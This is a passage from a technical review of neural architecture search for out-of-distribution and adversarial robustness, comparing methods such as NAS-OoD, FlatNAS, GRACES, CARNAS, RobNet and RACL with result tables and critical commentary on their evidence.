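"Suboptimal" only means that some other network of similar size did better, which would be true of almost any network chosen without shifted data. A search for ID accuracy would still help if the networks it chose beat the average network of their size. A fairer test would compare them with a random network from each interval.

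The loose rankings don't contradict the tight lines. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas the ID accuracies in the Small space span only 2.25 points. Suppose that each extra point of ID accuracy brings 0.9 points of OoD accuracy on average, and that individual networks scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of one point. The same trend then looks very different in the two settings, assuming normal distributions:

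| Networks compared | Standard deviation of ID accuracy (points) | R² | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 10 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Similar, as in the Small space | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

So ID accuracy can be excellent for rejecting bad candidates but poor for choosing among good ones. A search has to do both, and most search spaces contain mainly decent networks because people designed them that way. A robustness objective could exploit the scatter around the trend, to the extent that the scatter comes from the designs and not from chance in training. Even where the trend is tight, as on shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, Miller and colleagues conjecture that the line predicts OoD accuracy to within one percentage point, so two networks with equal ID accuracy could still differ by up to two points.

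The kind of shift also matters. Many of the tightest linear fits come from test sets that researchers built to resemble the original. OoD-ViT-NAS includes harder shifts, and two of its sets contain pictures selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong. Selecting pictures this way makes the test more like an attack, for which the mathematical model no longer predicts a linear relationship.

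### One kind of robustness and another

A search could optimize for robustness directly, but it would have to choose which kind. Jung and colleagues found that the rankings of the NAS-Bench-201 designs under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so a design that handles blur well may not handle noise well. Rankings under attack agreed more between different strengths of one attack than between different attacks. Across image datasets, rankings under the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) were positively correlated, but those under the stronger, multi-step attacks had correlations near zero or negative.

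Some of this disagreement is uninformative, because once most networks are near zero accuracy under attack, their ranking depends on a few images. One design that Jung and colleagues list as an example classifies 29.5% of images correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD) with a limit of ε = 1/255, 3.4% at 2/255 and none at 4/255.

Jung and colleagues ran four search methods on CIFAR-10, first with clean accuracy as the objective and then with accuracy under FGSM at ε = 1/255. Each search could look up at most 300 designs, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. The best method was local search, which starts from one design, scores the designs that differ from it in one operation, moves to a better one and repeats. The last column of the table gives the highest score of any design in the space, and the design with that score may differ from row to row.

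| Accuracy (%) | Local search for clean accuracy | Local search for FGSM accuracy | Best in the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.65 | 93.86 | 94.68 |
| FGSM | 63.95 | 69.10 | 69.24 |
| PGD | 41.17 | 48.27 | 58.85 |
| APGD | 18.74 | 23.18 | 54.02 |
| Square | 69.59 | 69.47 | 73.61 |
| Common corruptions | 56.90 | 56.57 | 58.55 |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it goes, and Square is an attack that only queries the network's outputs. All the attacks in the table use ε = 1/255.

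Both searches came within 0.15 points of the best possible score on their own objective, so the search method was not the limiting factor. Switching the objective to FGSM accuracy lowered clean accuracy by 0.79 points but raised accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD and 4.4 under APGD, which is a good trade-off for someone worried about those attacks. It did not improve accuracy under Square, and accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly with all four search methods.

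The FGSM search also fell about 31 points short of the best APGD score in the space. The table doesn't list the clean accuracy of the best design under APGD, so closing some of that gap may require giving up a lot of clean accuracy. Even so, a search that does almost perfectly on one attack can miss designs that are far better against another.

The design with the best clean accuracy differs from the one with the best average accuracy under corruption in only two of its six operations. Deleting one 3×3 convolution and enlarging a 1×1 convolution to 3×3 turns the first into the second. But changing any one operation in the first design lowers its accuracy under corruption, so a local search starting there would stop immediately, even if it were optimizing for that accuracy. Some single changes do improve robustness to attacks. For example, replacing one particular 3×3 convolution with average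 pooling does so and also reduces the number of weights.

### Searched and hand-designed networks under attack

The networks in these benchmarks come from search spaces that researchers sampled or tested in full. *On Adversarial Robustness*, by Devaguptapu and colleagues, compares networks that people actually use: the products of well-known searches for accuracy, such as DARTS, and hand-designed networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. None had adversarial training, and the attacks used a much larger limit of ε = 8/255. The table shows the best accuracy in each group, in per cent:

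| Dataset | FGSM, hand-designed | FGSM, searched | PGD, hand-designed | PGD, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.5 | 66.1 | 26.2 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.9 | 34.9 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet (top 5) | 61.9 | 59.6 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 72.2 | 64.5 | 27.6 | 19.3 |

"Top 5" means a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels. Flowers-102 is a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

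On both CIFAR datasets, the searched networks did better than the hand-designed ones under FGSM but much worse under PGD. On ImageNet and Flowers-102, the best hand-designed networks were the most robust under both attacks, which is the evidence that hand-designed networks overtake searched ones. Dataset size alone cannot explain the change, since Flowers-102 has only 8,189 images, far fewer than CIFAR-10.

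The ImageNet result also depends on comparing the best networks. The median searched network scored 55.3% under FGSM, against 46.3% for the median hand-designed one, and under PGD the medians were nearly equal. EfficientNet, which scales up a searched network, was the strongest family under PGD. Its best version scored 17.0%, against 10.5% for the best hand-designed network. The evidence that searched networks fall behind on large datasets is therefore weak.

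The reversal between FGSM and PGD on the CIFAR sets is much clearer, and it seems to conflict with the search experiment, where choosing by FGSM also improved accuracy under PGD. The size of the attack probably explains the difference. The gradient changes little over a distance of 1/255, so FGSM's one step does nearly as much harm as PGD's many small ones. The gradient can change a lot over 8/255, and a network that withstands FGSM's single step may still be fooled by PGD's smaller ones.

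Devaguptapu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether searching for accuracy harms robustness, because they compared cells within one search space. They trained four random cells from the DARTS space with the standard DARTS procedure and compared them with the cells that three searches had found there. The random cells averaged 95.6% clean accuracy and 14.5% under PGD, while the searched cells had about 97% clean accuracy and only 7% to 10% under PGD. This suggests that the searches favoured accurate designs that are easy to attack. However, with only four random cells and a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the difference could be partly due to chance.

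The other CIFAR-10 networks fit the same pattern. The hand-designed ones had the lowest clean accuracy, 93.5% to 94.8%, and scored 20% to 26% under PGD. ProxylessNAS had the highest clean accuracy, 97.9%, and scored 3.2% under PGD. But the networks were not all trained the same way. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights where they could and otherwise trained each network until it matched its published accuracy, so differences in training may have produced much of the trend.

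A search can give different results if it also targets robustness. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search for accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs, followed by adversarial training of the chosen design. The resulting networks also did well on harder tasks, so searched designs do not inevitably do worse than hand-designed ones there.

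## How can a search prepare for a distribution shift it has not seen?

A search for a network that copes with a distribution shift would ideally rank candidates on validation data from the new distribution, but usually nobody has those data yet. If researchers have them and use them in the search, the final test no longer measures how the network handles an unfamiliar shift.

Suppose three hospitals have supplied scans and a fourth will use the network. Each source of data is a domain. Researchers could rank candidate architectures on unused scans from the same three hospitals, on scans from a hospital left out of training, or on scans altered to look as if they came from elsewhere. They could also use a property of the trained network that seems to predict its performance on new data. Each option rests on an assumption about the fourth hospital that nobody can check in advance.

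### What the missing data cost

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the choice of validation data matters. Their testbed, DomainBed, compares nine training methods on seven image datasets, each with several domains. For every method and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of training settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

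- Training-domain validation sets aside some images from every training domain and picks the network that does best on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains one network per training domain, each time without that domain, and tests it on the missing one. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all the domains. This assumes that the new domain differs from the old ones in roughly the way they differ from each other.
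- Oracle selection uses images from the test domain itself. It isn't a fair way to test a method, but it shows what better selection might achieve.

The table gives average accuracy for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains.

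| Selection | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Whether IRM beats ordinary training depends on how the networks were selected. Its narrow lead under oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST, since it is 1.8 points behind on average on the other six datasets. On Colored MNIST, some of the 20 combinations gave IRM networks with about 70% accuracy, but the networks picked by training-domain validation had 51.8%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this happens because the validation images contain the same misleading correlations as the training images, so networks that rely on those correlations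 score higher in validation.

Leaving out a domain did worse, even though it seems a better way to prepare for a new one. With ordinary training, about four-fifths of the deficit comes from Colored MNIST, and the average on the other datasets falls by less than a point. The extra computation is a bigger obstacle for an architecture search, which would have to train every candidate three times if there were three training domains.

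Oracle selection improved ordinary training by 1.9 points, but no method beat ordinary training by more than one point when both used the same selection rule. Better selection may therefore help more than a better training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count the choice of architecture as part of selection, and they argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

### Generating the missing data

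NAS-OoD, the method of Bai and colleagues, creates its own validation data. It adds a generator to a gradient-based search like DARTS. The generator is a second network that turns a training image into an image from an invented domain, for example by changing its colours, textures or background. The search then solves

minimise over α, maximise over G: L_val(ŵ(α), α, G(x, k̃))

Here ŵ(α) stands for the trained weights (as in DARTS), x is a training image, G is the generator and k̃ is the label of the invented domain. Unlike DARTS, this search computes the validation loss on generated images, which the generator makes as hard as possible. It still trains the weights on real images, so the generated images influence only the choice of architecture.

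Like DARTS, the algorithm alternates between small steps. With μ for the step size and θ for the generator's weights, each batch of images leads to three updates:

1. w ← w − μ∇_w L_train(w, α, x), which trains the supernet on the real images.
2. θ ← θ + μ∇_θ L_val(w, α, G(x, k̃)), which makes the generated images harder for the supernet.
3. α ← α − μ∇_α L_val(w, α, G(x, k̃)), which shifts the architecture towards operations that do better on those images.

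Left alone, the generator could raise the loss by producing noise, or by turning a dog into a horse while the label still says "dog". Two additional losses discourage this, and the algorithm adjusts the generator to reduce them before it makes the three updates. The cycle loss is

L_cycle = ‖G(G(x, k̃), k) − x‖₁

The cycle-consistency loss has the generator translate an image into the invented domain and back to its original domain, then adds up the absolute differences from the original image. This penalises the generator for erasing content, such as a dog, that it could not restore on the way back. The label loss feeds the generated image to a separate classifier and penalises the generator if the classifier no longer gives the original label.

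The label loss can penalise useful changes to an image, because Bai and colleagues trained that classifier on the same training data. If it recognises cows partly by the grass under them, replacing the grass with sand will raise the label loss. This pushes the generator towards keeping the grass, although the search needs images such as a cow on sand. How much this matters depends on how heavily the classifier relies on such clues.

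### How much the generated images add

Bai and colleagues tested NAS-OoD on NICO, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs whose contexts, such as "on snow" or "in water", differ between training and test. It averaged 85.16% accuracy with about 3.1 million parameters. The best method using ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, reached 82.67%.

Their comparisons with other searches show where the improvement came from. SNAS and ISTA-NAS are gradient-based searches without generated images.

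| Network | Accuracy on NICO | Accuracy with the IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 75.19% | 60.58% |
| Random designs from the search space | 78.68% | – |
| DARTS | 79.61% | 77.26% |
| SNAS | 83.00% | 79.73% |
| ISTA-NAS | 83.63% | 80.09% |
| NAS-OoD without the cycle loss | 83.86% | – |
| NAS-OoD | 85.16% | – |

NAS-OoD beats random designs by 6.5 points, but ISTA-NAS gains 5 of those points without a synthetic shift. Without the cycle loss, NAS-OoD is only 0.2 points ahead of ISTA-NAS, so the generated images seem to help only when they are kept realistic. Bai and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so even the full 1.5-point advantage over ISTA-NAS is uncertain.

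Random designs also beat ResNet-18 by 3.5 points. The search space may suit these images, but the gap may also come from training, because Bai and colleagues trained NAS-OoD and the ResNet-18 methods with different optimisers. Training a ResNet-18 with the NAS-OoD recipe would help separate these explanations. It would also be useful to compare NAS-OoD with a search that scores candidates on a held-out context, the obvious alternative to generating images.

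Adding the IRM penalty lowered the accuracy of all three ordinary searches by 2 to 4 points. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 15 points with no search involved, so IRM probably works badly on NICO, at least with the settings Bai and colleagues used. They suggest instead that a search can reduce the ordinary loss and ignore the penalty.

### Drawings and fingerprints

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Networks train on three of these styles and are tested on the fourth. Bai and colleagues report two average accuracies for NAS-OoD, 84.23% and 83.89%, with different scores for art and photographs. Bai (2022) repeats both averages in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Both are higher than the 82.80% of the best ResNet-18 method.

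However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% on PACS by training a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, though it has more than seven times as many parameters as the NAS-OoD networks. They credit their strong results to the larger network, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. NAS-OoD's main advantage on PACS is therefore the small size of its networks.

Pretraining matters far more than the search. The ResNet-18 methods started from weights trained on ImageNet. When Bai and colleagues trained everything from scratch, ResNet-18 with ordinary training fell from 79.05% to 42.56%. NAS-OoD was still the best method at 53.80%, but its 2.8-point lead over the next best was less than a tenth of that drop.

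The fingerprint data come from sensors on three brands of phone, and the network is tested on a sensor missing from its training data. NAS-OoD reached 98.77% accuracy, against 95.83% for the best alternative and 93.05% for ordinary training. Bai and colleagues say this cuts errors by around 70% compared with the best alternative.

The comparison may be less precise than it looks. Apart from rounding, all 27 scores for the nine other methods are multiples of 1/96, as they would be if each sensor's test set had 96 fingerprints. The scores for NAS-OoD don't fit that pattern, so it may have had a different test set. If there were 96 fingerprints per sensor, the best alternative made 12 errors in 288 and ordinary training made 20, and a few more or fewer errors would change the ranking.

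Bai and colleagues also took designs found on PACS and NICO and fine-tuned them on the fingerprints:

| Dataset used for the search | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs as the test style | 3.15 | 98.40% |
| PACS, cartoons as the test style | 3.44 | 97.68% |
| NICO Animal | 3.25 | 94.41% |
| NICO Vehicle | 3.00 | 90.73% |

The PACS designs transferred well, but the NICO Vehicle design did worse than ordinary training of a ResNet-18. A design found by preparing for one shift can evidently be mediocre under another. Bai and colleagues suggest that designs with more parameters may transfer better, but the PACS photograph design is smaller than the NICO Animal design and scores four points higher. Fine-tuning may also have kept weights learned on the first dataset, in which case the results reflect those weights as well as the designs.

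### Looking for flat minima

A search cannot leave out a training domain when there is only one. *G-NAS* (2024) uses a single domain to search for object detectors, which are networks that locate and label objects. It adds a penalty meant to stop the network from relying only on the features that are easiest to learn.

Another approach is to look for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the training loss. This may help with shifted inputs because some changes to the inputs have the same effect as changes to the weights. In a single linear layer, for example, multiplying a weight by 1.05 has the same effect as multiplying the input it acts on by 1.05. A network that tolerates small changes to its weights therefore also tolerates some changes to its inputs, although real shifts can be much larger and more complicated.

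Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2024), in *FlatNAS*, built a search on this idea. It measures flatness by adding random noise to the weights:

R = average of E(w + σz ⊙ w) − E(w)

E is the training error, z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its own random number. With σ = 0.05, a typical weight changes by about 5%. FlatNAS averages over 20 draws of z and gives each candidate the score

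λ · (validation error) + (1 − λ) · γR

where a lower score is better, λ sets the importance of accuracy, and γ puts the two terms on a similar scale. An evolutionary search looks for designs with a low score and few parameters, starting from 100 candidates and adding 8 in each of 30 rounds. Every candidate trains with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers the weights towards flat minima. The whole search uses only in-distribution data.

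Gambella and colleagues compared FlatNAS with a plain search that optimized for accuracy and few parameters. They also retrained the plain search's design with SAM to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the design. Corruption error is the average error on the common corruptions.

| Network | R on CIFAR-10 | Corruption error, CIFAR-10 | Corruption error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
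| Plain search, standard training | 17.51 | 34.58% | 53.93% |
| Plain search, retrained with SAM | 2.18 | 31.48% | 50.76% |
| FlatNAS, λ = 0.1 | 7.85 | 35.26% | 56.35% |
| FlatNAS, λ = 0.5 | 2.11 | 26.58% | 48.71% |
| FlatNAS, λ = 0.9 | 6.18 | 30.19% | 51.66% |

With λ = 0.5, FlatNAS lowers corruption error on CIFAR-10 by 8 points compared with the plain search. Retraining the plain search's design with SAM accounts for 3.1 of those points, and the new design accounts for the other 4.9. On CIFAR-100, SAM accounts for 3.2 points and the new design for 2.

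Flatness doesn't explain the 4.9 points, though. The SAM-trained plain design and the best FlatNAS design have almost the same R, 2.18 and 2.11, but very different corruption errors. The FlatNAS search that gave flatness the most weight, with λ = 0.1, found a network that is less flat than either and has the highest corruption error in the table.

Image size might explain part of the difference. The search also chose the input resolution, between 128 and 224 pixels, and Gambella and colleagues generated the corruptions separately at each resolution. Two designs with different resolutions were therefore tested on different corrupted images, and the same amount of noise per pixel can do more or less harm depending on image size. Testing both designs at one resolution would show whether image size contributed to the difference.

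The results also depend heavily on λ, and finding that 0.5 is the best of the three values requires testing on the corrupted images. Averaged over the three values, FlatNAS is 0.8 points better than the SAM-trained plain design on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points worse on CIFAR-100. Still, 0.5 is a natural default, and someone who had chosen it on CIFAR-10 would have gained 2 points on CIFAR-100.

FlatNAS's designs had more large filters, including 7×7 ones, than those from the plain search. NAS-OoD's designs had larger filters than random designs, and more dilated convolutions, which spread a filter's inputs over a wider area. Bai and colleagues suggest that covering a wider area helps a network use shape and context instead of colour and texture. This is plausible, and enlarging the filters of otherwise identical designs would test it directly.

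Flatness can also describe the space of designs, where a design lies in a flat region if changing one of its operations barely changes its accuracy. *Neighborhood-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) took the 100 NAS-Bench-201 designs with the lowest validation error on CIFAR-10 and split them by how much their neighbours' errors varied. The 50 designs in flat regions and the 50 in sharp ones had nearly equal average validation errors, 14.55% and 14.57%, but the flat group generalised better, especially on CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. However, each design was trained separately on each dataset, so the result concerns how well a design suits new training data and doesn't show that a trained network will stay accurate after a shift.

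*Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) steers gradient-based searches towards such flat regions. The paper reports that highly accurate designs cluster together, with no drop in accuracy along the paths between them, while poor designs tend to be isolated. This should make good designs easier to reach by small changes, but the finding is about accuracy, and robust designs may not cluster in the same way.

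### A different architecture for every input

All these searches fix one design before the new data arrive. *Graph Neural Architecture Search Under Distribution Shifts* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces GRACES, a method that lets the architecture depend on each input. Its inputs are graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly updates the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours, and the available operations differ in how they combine them.

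GRACES first uses an encoder to summarise the graph as a list of numbers, h. Each operation o in a layer has its own learned list q_o, scaled to length one, and its share in that layer is

share of o = exp(h · q_o) / (sum of exp(h · q) over all operations in the layer)

GRACES weights candidate operations with the softmax from DARTS, but its weights vary from graph to graph. It also keeps the weighted mix instead of choosing the operation with the largest weight and retraining, because a test graph may need a combination that no training graph used.

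Qin and colleagues tested GRACES on Spurious-Motif, a set of 18,000 artificial graphs. Each graph joins a large base (a tree, ladder or wheel) to a small motif (a cycle, house or crane), and only the motif determines the label. Each motif appears with one particular base with probability b in the training data, but motif and base are independent in the test data, so a network that has learned to recognise the base will fail.

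With b = 0.7, GRACES averaged 65.7% accuracy over ten runs, compared with 50.6% for DARTS and 54.1% for the best hand-designed network. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. Forcing GRACES to choose a single operation per layer reduced its accuracy to 42.8%, below the 52.8% from blending all operations equally. So the benefit comes from a flexible blend rather than a better fixed design. Qin and colleagues compare the method to attention and to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined.

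The paper suggests that the improvement comes from the encoder picking up the base, which is surprising because the base is the misleading part of the graph. Graphs with the same base then get similar blends. If a blend handles only graphs with tree bases, it cannot use the base to guess the label, so it has to learn the motif.

*Causal-aware Graph Neural Architecture Search under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach. Its method, CARNAS, scores every edge in a graph, keeps the highest-scoring ones as the part that should determine the label, and chooses the blend from that part alone. During training, it mixes in leftover parts of other graphs and penalises any resulting change in the blend. CARNAS does much better than GRACES on Spurious-Motif, which suggests that ignoring the base works better than sorting graphs by it, though the methods also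 differ in other ways.

Another successor, DCGAS, generates extra training graphs and gives more weight to the informative ones (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Data-Augmented Curriculum Graph Neural Architecture Search under Distribution Shifts*). A further successor, MNNAS, chooses a separate blend for every node, based partly on how many neighbours the node has (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025, *NodeNAS*).

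The table compares these methods on the hardest version of Spurious-Motif (b = 0.9) and on two sets of real molecules, HIV and BACE. For HIV and BACE, the network predicts properties of test molecules whose structural frameworks differ from those in training. The score on these two sets is the percentage chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Method | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | HIV | BACE |
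|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed network | 46.4% | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| GRACES | 50.9% | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| DCGAS | 61.4% | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| CARNAS | 87.2% | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| MNNAS | 93.2% | 76.6 | 84.7 |

Accuracy on the artificial graphs nearly doubled in three years, but the gains on BACE were modest. On HIV, the best method is only 1.3 points ahead of the best hand-designed network, and MNNAS is behind that network. Methods designed to separate a motif from a misleading base do very well when the data contain that problem, but molecules may differ in ways that this separation doesn't capture.

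On SIDER, a real dataset of drug side effects, Li and colleagues report a score of 83.4 for CARNAS, about 20 points above the best earlier method's 63.5. The later MNNAS scores 65.5. CARNAS beats DCGAS by less than half a point on the other two real datasets, so the SIDER result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

Li and colleagues search for architectures without validation data, since the blend comes from the graph itself. But someone still has to choose what share of the edges to keep and how strong to make the penalties, and doing so for an unseen distribution is the same selection problem that DomainBed measured.

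## How does a search for resistance to adversarial attack work?

A new hospital's scans do not depend on the network that will read them. An attacker's images do, because the attacker looks for the change that does the most harm to that particular network. The full objective of a search for resistance to attack therefore nests three problems:

minimise over α: average over validation images of max_δ L(ŵ(α), α, x + δ, y)

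where ŵ(α) is the w that minimises the average over training images of max_δ L(w, α, x + δ, y)

As before, α describes the architecture, w is the weights, and x is an image with label y. The attacker picks the change δ to x, within the limit ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low, and the search looks for the architecture that does best after such training.

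Nobody can solve these problems exactly for a real network, and even approximate solutions are slow to compute. Adversarial training commonly computes seven gradients to attack each batch of images and one more to update the weights, which is about eight times the work of ordinary training. Search methods differ mainly in how they avoid this extra computation.

### Why one attack is not enough

An attack may fail even when a harmful change to the input exists. Accuracy under any single attack is therefore an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can overestimate the robustness of some networks more than others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, gave several networks the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ε = 8/255. Under the single-step FGSM attack, AmoebaNet, a design from an evolutionary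 search, scored 56.4% and the hand-designed DenseNet-121 scored 54.1%. Under 20 steps of PGD, AmoebaNet fell to 39.5% and DenseNet-121 only to 47.9%. A search that ranked these two by FGSM accuracy would have chosen AmoebaNet, even though DenseNet-121 was more accurate under the stronger attack.

Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. Devaguptapu and colleagues reported 20% to 26% accuracy under PGD for hand-designed CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training. Dong and colleagues used ten PGD steps with the same ε and reported 0.0% accuracy for ResNet-18 and 0.1% for DenseNet-121.

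Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to make results comparable. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) describe the four attacks in *NERO-Net*. Two are versions of APGD, one of which raises the usual training loss while the other pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth is Square, the query-only attack. A network gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four.

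Some networks have gradients that mislead an attacker without making the network any safer. Square helps detect this because it only queries the network. If it does more harm than a gradient-based attack, the gradients may be misleading. In Valentim and colleagues' tests on adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points beyond the two APGD attacks, so they served mostly as a check on the APGD results.

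### Briefly training and attacking the candidates

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, solved all three problems approximately. They built a supernet whose cells use only 3×3 separable convolutions (which need less computation than standard ones), skip connections and deleted edges. For each batch of images, the algorithm picks a random candidate from the supernet, attacks it with PGD, and updates the shared weights on the attacked images. They then drew 1,000 candidates, gave each three more epochs (passes through the data) of adversarial training, and tested them under PGD. Their average accuracy was 50.3%, but many did far worse.

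The robust designs had more connections. A simple linear classifier could tell the 300 most robust designs from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy, and almost every operation was associated with greater robustness. But in this search space, more operations usually means more convolutions and therefore more weights, so larger size may explain part of this finding.

Guo and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing designs within three size classes. Among small and medium designs, robust accuracy rose with the share of convolutions between consecutive nodes rather than on edges that skip a node. This is consistent with Jung and colleagues' finding that stacked convolutions have an advantage under ordinary training.

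They also searched a much larger space, in which every cell can be different, and needed a quick way to reject bad candidates. For each cell they computed

G(x) = average over positions of F_in(x) × F_out(x)

where F_in and F_out are the features entering and leaving the cell, and × multiplies every entering feature by every leaving one. The score is the average of ‖G(x) − G(x′)‖², with x′ the attacked version of x. It rests on the assumption that an attack which barely disturbs the relation between a cell's input and output will do little harm to the final answer. In 50 candidates, a large distance in the deeper cells went with a large gap between clean and robust accuracy. But a bad classifier can have a small gap too, so the survivors still need a test under attack.

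The resulting network, RobNet-free, has 5.5 million parameters and scored 52.6% under 100 steps of PGD. With the same training, DenseNet-121 scored 47.5% with 7.0 million parameters and almost identical clean accuracy. WideResNet-28-10, a widened ResNet with 36.5 million parameters, scored 46.9%, though its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. The comparison predates AutoAttack, so the gain of about five points applies to PGD and similar attacks.

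### Limiting how far the loss can rise

Other methods replace the attack with a formula that a gradient-based search can optimise directly. RACL, the method of Dong and colleagues, limits the Lipschitz constant λ, the largest factor by which a change in the input can change the loss. An attack of size ε can then raise the loss by at most λε. RACL estimates it as

λ ≤ C × product over all nodes of (sum over incoming edges of β × sum over operations of α_o λ_o)

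Here β is the weight of an edge, α_o is the weight of an operation on it, and C covers the parts that the search doesn't change. The operation's own constant, λ_o, is 0 for "zeroize" and 1 for a skip connection. For a convolution, it is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch an input.

RACL draws α and β from log-normal distributions, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ln λ is also roughly normal, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. Requiring λ to stay below a target λ* with probability η then becomes

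μ + Φ⁻¹(η) × σ ≤ ln λ*

With η = 0.9, which worked best, Φ⁻¹(η) is 1.28. The algorithm uses σ² instead of σ to make the constraint easier to handle. The search tends to avoid operations with very uncertain weights because they make the constraint harder to meet.

The product formula is not a reliable bound, because it multiplies the nodes' constants as if the nodes were connected in a single chain. If every edge into one node were "zeroize", the formula would give λ = 0, implying that no attack could change the loss, even though the signal can still pass through other nodes. The formula can also be far too pessimistic. The supernet has eight cells with four such nodes each, so if every factor were 1.5, the product would be about 430,000. It is safer to treat the formula as a penalty that may steer the search towards less sensitive designs.

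The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the same kind of adversarial training, with ε = 8/255. RACL builds on PC-DARTS, a variant of DARTS, and NASNet comes from an earlier search for accuracy. The RobNet-free row comes from Guo and colleagues, and the other rows come from Dong and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 78.4% | 49.8% | 45.6% |
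| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 82.7% | 54.1% | 47.9% |
| PC-DARTS | 3.6 | 83.9% | 52.7% | 41.9% |
| NASNet | 3.8 | 83.7% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| RobNet-medium | 5.7 | 78.3% | 54.6% | 49.1% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 | 82.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 83.9% | 57.4% | 49.3% |

RACL beats PC-DARTS by 7.4 points under PGD with the same size and clean accuracy, but PC-DARTS is the weakest network in the table. RACL leads NASNet, whose search did not account for robustness, by only 1.3 points. Dong and colleagues included RobNet-medium in their comparison but left out RobNet-free, which is slightly smaller and beats RACL by 3.4 points.

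RACL's own control experiments also suggest that the Lipschitz bound does little by itself. Under ten steps of PGD, RACL scored 53.3%. With the bound but without the log-normal distributions, it scored 48.1%, compared with 47.4% for PC-DARTS. Changing two search settings moved the result between 45.5% and 53.3%, a wider gap than most of the differences between methods.

### Penalising slope and curvature

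Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, add a robustness score R to the outer problem of DARTS and leave the inner problem as ordinary training:

minimise over α: L_val(ŵ(α), α) − γR(ŵ(α), α)

R has two versions. The first is based on certification, which proves that no attack below a certain size can change an answer. For each operation, the method computes two linear functions that the output must lie between. Chaining these through the network gives limits on the final output that hold for every permitted attack. This is the only method here whose score covers attacks nobody has thought of, but computing its gradients in a large search space takes a long time.

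The second version is faster. It uses the Jacobian, which records how strongly each output responds to each input value:

R = −ε × average over images and outputs of ‖J_k(x)‖₁

J_k(x) is the gradient of output k, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of its entries. If an output's gradient is 0.3 for one pixel value and −0.4 for another, changing each value by 0.1 can shift the output by at most about 0.07. The calculation assumes that the network is linear between the original image and the attacked one. FGSM makes the same assumption, which fails when ε is large. Halving all of a network's outputs would also halve its Jacobian without changing any prediction, so a better R does not always mean a more robust network. Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless report that their designs resisted attacks better than several earlier robust searches and were more accurate on clean images.

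AdvRush goes after the curvature instead. Near an image, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes from point to point. DSRNA penalises steep slopes, like those in g. AdvRush, as Gambella and colleagues describe it, penalises the large eigenvalues of H, which measure how sharply the loss bends in its most curved directions. A penalty of this kind need not compute H. It can compare the gradients at two nearby points, as in ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖², where z is a direction and h a short distance.

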